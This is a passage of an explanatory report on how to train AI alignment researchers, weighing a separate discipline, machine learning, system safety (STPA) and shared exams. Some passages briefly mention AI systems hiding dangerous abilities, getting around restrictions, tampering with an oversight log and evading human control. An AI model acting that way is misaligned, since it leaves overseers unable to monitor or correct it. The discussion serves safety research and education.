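Alignment researchers may also still be needed after AI becomes better than people at AI research. Lifland and colleagues think that companies are not on track to align such a system, and that using a misaligned one to build its successors would be extremely dangerous. Someone would have to decide whether to trust the system's own alignment research, and a person who has never done any would be badly placed to judge it. Lifland and colleagues want an industry-wide pause followed by an international agreement. If governments and companies agreed to a pause, a student who started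 a doctorate in 2027 could finish in time to help.

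## Whether alignment should become a separate discipline

People who think the world needs more alignment researchers disagree about who should train them. Some want degrees and professorships in alignment. Others would keep the subject within machine learning or give much of the work to safety engineers. Some researchers think it is too early to decide what a degree should teach.

### Degrees, journals and posts of its own

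*International Programme on AI Evaluations*, written by the organisers of a new course on testing AI systems, argues that AI safety should have academic courses as it matures. The organisers think a credential could help employers and officials know whom to trust. They planned a pilot of about 20 hours a week from February to April 2026, followed by a week in Valencia. They planned to offer a full master's degree in the next academic year. *AI Evaluation Programme* calls the course a first step towards a formal academic discipline.

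Other researchers want better standards for published work. *An Alignment Journal* argues that informal review on sites such as the Alignment Forum is very uneven, because a few popular papers get close scrutiny while most get little expert attention. The planned journal would pay reviewers and credit them by name.

The argument for making alignment a separate discipline is that a newcomer's skill now depends on which mentor has room for them, and much of the best knowledge is held by a few companies. If a company closes its alignment team, its training stops too. A university department would keep teaching, and a tenured professor could publish an unwelcome result about a developer's model.

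A degree only helps with this if people outside the companies can teach it and someone keeps paying them. The Valencia pilot was funded by Open Philanthropy, which also funds much of the rest of the field, and relied on expert mentors for its final projects. A degree might therefore depend at first on much the same donors and mentors as the fellowships. But UPV, the technical university in Valencia, describes José Hernández-Orallo as the course's driving force, and he is a full professor there, so his post should outlast the grant.

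A journal would do less than a separate discipline, because it could usefully improve reviewing but would not create teaching posts. *Proceedings of ILIAD*, which describes a trial publication from an alignment conference with about 120 attendees, cites game theory and cybernetics as fields that benefited from a conference followed by a journal. Cybernetics is an awkward precedent, since its researchers dispersed into other fields anyway.

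The most authoritative call for a new discipline is the National Academies' *Machine Learning for Safety-Critical Applications* (2025). It finds that putting machine learning safely into physical systems, such as self-driving cars, requires a new engineering discipline that draws on both machine learning and systems engineering. In the National Academies' *Making Machine Learning Safer in High Stakes Settings*, George Pappas explains that safety engineers restrict where a system may operate, while machine-learning researchers want a model that works everywhere. The committee did not focus on chatbots, so its finding supports a discipline that combines two existing ones more than a separate one for alignment.

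### Staying inside machine learning

*What Is AI Safety?* quotes a 2021 passage in which Dan Hendrycks and colleagues define "ML safety" as a kind of machine-learning research. The Center for Security and Emerging Technology, a Washington think tank, also calls AI safety an area of machine-learning research.

There are good practical reasons for this view. Most alignment researchers run experiments on neural networks, and in a separate department they would still need other people's models, computing and methods. Developers can also adopt a result quickly, as they did with training from human preferences. Machine-learning courses can draw on other fields too. In *Machine Learning in Production* at Carnegie Mellon University, Kaestner and Vasilescu (2025) teach students to treat a model as an unreliable component and to analyse its possible mistakes with methods from safety engineering.

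But the most capable models, and many of the people who understand them best, are in companies. A university's machine-learning department has no more access to an unreleased model than an alignment department would. If access is what matters, universities should negotiate it with developers and arrange student placements with them, whether or not alignment has its own department.

Machine learning also has its own standards for good work. The National Academies observe that researchers mostly evaluate a model by itself, and usually only on how accurately it does a task. A student who finds that an accurate model is dangerous in use may struggle to publish the result. Some alignment research would not fit within machine learning at all, such as arguments about whether very capable systems would tend to seek power. *What Is AI Safety?* makes this objection to defining AI safety as a branch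 of safety engineering, and it applies equally well to treating alignment as a branch of machine learning.

Researchers on fairness in machine learning found a compromise by getting their own reviewers without leaving computer science. *Axes for Sociotechnical Inquiry in AI Research* (Dean, Gilbert and colleagues, 2021) describes how the fairness researchers' workshop at a machine-learning conference grew into a separate conference that combines technical and legal ideas.

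### Borrowing from system safety

Nancy Leveson, a professor of aeronautics at MIT, argues that accidents often happen when every part works as designed. A more reliable part would not prevent them. Leveson (2024), in *A Powerful New Approach to Safety Engineering*, wants engineers to concentrate on constraints, meaning rules about what the whole system must never do. Her method, System-Theoretic Process Analysis (STPA), has four steps:

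1. List the losses to prevent, and the hazards, which are states of the system that could lead to them.
2. Draw who or what controls each part of the system, and what feedback each controller gets.
3. For each control action, ask what happens if it is missing, wrong, badly timed, or lasts too long or too short a time.
4. Find out why each of these might happen, and write constraints to prevent it.

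Suppose a hospital lets an AI agent delete old files while an administrator watches a log and can stop it. The loss is harm to a patient, and the hazard is a doctor lacking a record they need. The administrator's main control action is the stop command. Analysts notice that the command could come too late, because the log updates every hour and the agent can delete a thousand files in a minute. They add a constraint that deleted files must stay recoverable for 30 days. Nothing had broken, and testing the agent's accuracy would not have revealed the problem.

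Dobbe (2022) applies Leveson's ideas to AI in *System Safety and Artificial Intelligence*. A controller, whether a person or a machine, needs a goal, a way to act, feedback, and a model of the thing it controls. The hospital administrator lacked timely feedback. Dobbe also discusses a fatal crash in 2016, in which a Tesla on Autopilot drove into a truck crossing the road. Investigators found that the car let its driver stop paying attention for long periods, and that the system had not been designed to recognise a crossing truck, so software that did its intended job more reliably would not have saved him.

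*Toward Comprehensive Risk Assessments and Assurance of AI-Based Systems* (Khlaaf, 2023) argues that alignment does not ensure safety. An aligned system does what people intend, which an engineer would call meeting its requirements, and a system can meet its requirements and still hurt someone. For example, a self-driving car must get into the correct lane before a turn, and a separate safety rule forbids it from forcing another driver to brake, accelerate or corner at more than 2 metres per second squared. The car could get into the correct lane while breaking the safety rule.

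Khlaaf would assess a general-purpose model separately for each use and set of operating conditions, much as aviation authorities approve a particular aircraft design rather than vehicles in general. These assessments could build on MIL-STD-882. *Safety Co-Option and Compromised National Security* (2025) warns that AI developers instead want to use broad tests of a model's capabilities to justify putting it in defence systems.

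Kroll, Smart and colleagues (2026), in *Unsafe at any AUC*, argue that AI is not so new that researchers must reinvent safety. They think much AI safety research merely makes models work better. One of their examples is a program that chose which patients should get extra care. It used past spending as a measure of medical need, and because less was spent on Black patients with the same conditions, it underestimated how ill they were.

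That example illustrates alignment equally well, since the developers had given the program a poor substitute for their actual goal. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (2026), which approaches AI from safety engineering, calls a badly specified goal a well-established hazard. The two fields share more problems than Kroll and colleagues' criticism suggests.

### Systems that nobody fully specified

The usual reply is that safety engineers are used to systems that somebody designed. An aircraft has a specification, and its makers know most of the ways its parts can fail. Lee, Zhu and colleagues (2026) point out in *A Structured Approach to Safety Case Construction for AI Systems* that developers train a language model on a simple objective, such as predicting the next word, and discover afterwards what it can do. Its behaviour also varies with the prompt, and a company that rents the model may get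 a new version without notice.

Khlaaf accepts much of this. A model's design determines how it learns but not what it learns, so nobody can yet estimate how likely its failures are in the way engineers do for ordinary control equipment. The National Academies add that existing methods for mathematically checking neural networks cannot give meaningful guarantees for models as large as those behind chatbots.

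This objection is strong against methods that depend on failure rates but weaker against STPA. The hospital's analysts needed to know what the agent could do, but not how its network worked. Lee and colleagues themselves keep the safety case, a structured argument that a system is acceptably safe, and adapt it to models that change. Dietterich (2025), in *Integrating machine learning into safety-critical systems*, similarly treats safety as continual redesign, with engineers watching for near misses after release.

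A harder problem is that the hospital's analysts assumed the agent would leave the log and the recoverable files alone. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) notes that advanced systems might hide dangerous abilities or get around restrictions, and that older industries became safe by learning from accidents. By the National Academies' figures, a person could now fly on a commercial jet every day for about 25,000 years before being in a fatal accident, but airlines learned from many crashes to reach that level of safety. AI developers cannot count on learning this way if the first serious accident might be irreversible.

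There is little evidence on how well STPA works on AI systems. *STAMP/STPA Informed Characterization of Factors Leading to Loss of Control* (2025) used STPA to identify ways of losing control of an AI, but only in a very simple kind of control system and without comparing it with other methods. *From Silos to Systems* (2024) says that engineers have traditionally used STPA where people agree on what counts as unsafe, as they do about plane crashes.

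Dividing the work between safety engineers and alignment researchers seems more sensible than having them compete for it. McDermid, Jia and Habli (2025), in *Upstream and Downstream AI Safety*, call the safety of a model in a particular use "downstream" and the general dangers of the model itself, such as evading human control, "upstream". Safety engineers are well prepared for downstream work. Somebody also has to do the upstream work of finding out whether the agent would tamper with the log, and that is alignment research. Dobbe's conditions require this work too, because an administrator cannot control an agent without a reasonably accurate idea of how it behaves.

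Safety engineers can still help upstream. McDermid and colleagues suggest checking the safeguards around a model for shared causes of failure. For example, two filters built on the same language model might miss the same attack.

### A field without a paradigm

The philosopher Thomas Kuhn used "paradigm" for an achievement, such as Newton's mechanics, that shows a field's researchers which problems to work on and what a good solution looks like. He argued that before a field has a paradigm, rival schools each start from their own foundations and disagree about what counts as progress.

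In 2021 the researcher John Wentworth said that alignment had not reached this stage. Adam Shimi started an incubator for new approaches in 2022 because he thought the available mentors steered newcomers towards a few existing ones. *What Is AI Safety?* also finds no consensus on which topics belong to AI safety.

If this is right, a fixed curriculum could do lasting harm. One written in 2016 would probably have concentrated on agents that learn by trial and error in simulated worlds and included little on language models, which most alignment experiments now use. Its professors would have had career reasons to defend it when the field changed. Founders of new institutions also have reasons to prefer respectable topics. Jess Riedel, a physicist involved in planning the alignment journal, worries that even a slight impression of softness could hurt it at the start, which makes some philosophical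 work risky to publish even if it is important.

However, avoiding degrees does not keep the field open to unusual ideas. MATS already chooses mentors by the ratings of established researchers, and its fellows mostly work on their mentors' topics. A university that let its professors choose their own research might support more unusual ideas than MATS does.

Engineers have also taught useful skills long before their theories were settled. France founded a school for bridge and road engineers in Paris in 1747, when nobody had a reliable general theory of how beams bend. The school had no regular professors at first, so students learned from more advanced classmates and by working on real projects under Jean-Rodolphe Perronet, who built some of the finest stone bridges of the century. Claude-Louis Navier, who taught there from 1819, at first misplaced the line inside a loaded beam where squeezing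 changes to stretching, and corrected the error in lectures published in 1826.

The school therefore spread an early mistake, but the mistake did not last long, and the school's graduates could still build bridges. Alignment researchers may take longer to notice their errors, because a badly aligned model can look fine for years, while a bad bridge sags. The French example supports teaching people to run careful experiments but gives little support to an official list of alignment's main problems.

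### Trainees who make AI more capable

Any of these routes could train people who then work on AI capabilities, meaning research that makes models more powerful. Someone who can design a good experiment on a language model is useful to both alignment and capabilities teams, and the capabilities teams may have more jobs.

The best data come from the 2024 MATS survey, in which only one of 72 alumni reported working on capabilities. MATS later mentioned two more who had replied late. Two of the three worked at Anthropic on pretraining, the stage that gives a language model most of its abilities, though one of them also worked on alignment. The third was at a startup incubator, working on companies meant to improve AI safety.

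These numbers are reassuring but incomplete, since more than half of the alumni did not reply. If a tenth of the non-respondents worked on capabilities, the share among all alumni would be about 6%. The 2025 survey does not show how many alumni worked on capabilities, because MATS recorded how many respondents worked for leading developers but not what they did there.

People who run such programmes can answer that developers would fill their capabilities jobs anyway. Suppose a course trains 100 people, of whom 80 go into alignment and 5 into capabilities. If 600 people already work on alignment and 10,000 on capabilities, the course enlarges the alignment workforce by 13% and the capabilities workforce by 0.05%. Some trainees also create alignment jobs for others. MATS says that about 10% of its alumni have co-founded AI safety startups, and one survey respondent said that Apollo Research,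 which tests models for deception, would not exist without the programme.

This answer is reasonable, but it assumes that the five are ordinary recruits, and one exceptional researcher could matter more than the percentages suggest. Many of the 80 might also have found their own way into alignment.

A harder problem is that researchers can help make models more capable without ever leaving alignment jobs. Training from human preferences began as alignment research and helped turn language models into popular products, which brought developers more money to build stronger ones. A survey of job titles would not detect this. A course could reduce the risk by teaching skills that are mainly useful for checking models, such as auditing them for hidden flaws, though developers can also use those skills to improve their products. The risk is probably greatest if alignment remains part of machine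 learning, since most employers in that field want more capable models.

### Arrangements in between

A university could make changes short of founding a new department, such as offering a master's year to people who already have another degree or sharing a professor between two departments. Organisations that train or hire researchers could also agree on a practical examination. The table gives the likely reaction of people who hold each view.

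| View | Master's year | Joint post | Shared examination |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alignment needs its own discipline | A good first step | Too dependent on older departments | A common standard at last |
| It belongs in machine learning | Fine as a specialism | The best option | Fine if it tests experiments |
| Much of the work is system safety | Good if it includes hazard analysis | Good if one department is safety engineering | Should cover a system in use as well as a model |
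| It is too early for a fixed curriculum | Risky if the content is compulsory | Good if the professor can change topic | Better than a syllabus, if the tasks keep changing |

A master's year suits a field that needs people with different backgrounds. Oxford is launching a 12-month degree in a neighbouring subject, law, governance and AI, which will take its first students in 2027–28, according to the Oxford Faculty of Law's *Faculty of Law and DPIR launch new MSc*. In an alignment version, a physicist or a safety engineer could spend the year studying machine learning and doing a long research project. But if the shortest forecasts for advanced AI are right, even a year is slow. Iliad, the organisation behind the conference proceedings, is adding three fellowship cohorts in 2026 because of short timelines, according to Gietelink Oldenziel.

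Joint posts are quicker to set up than a new department because they use departments that already exist. Hernández-Orallo, for instance, combines his chair in Valencia with a research post at Cambridge. But each department may expect the other to value the work. A professor shared between computer science and safety engineering could publish a fine hazard analysis of an AI agent and find that neither department counts it towards promotion. The contract should specify who will judge the work.

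A shared examination looks like the most promising of the three, because it does not require people to agree on how candidates should learn. Candidates could spend a day auditing several unfamiliar models, some with planted flaws and some without, and a second day deciding whether a hospital should use one of them. A MATS fellow, a doctoral student and a safety engineer could all take it. The examiners could replace the tasks every year, so courses would have less reason to drill students on last year's flaws.

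Employers would have to want the results of an alignment exam, or it would be dropped, as the American licence exam for software engineers was. Developers and government testing institutes could start by giving the exam to their own experienced researchers. If those researchers scored no better than newcomers, the examiners would need to change the tasks before anyone used them to choose staff.
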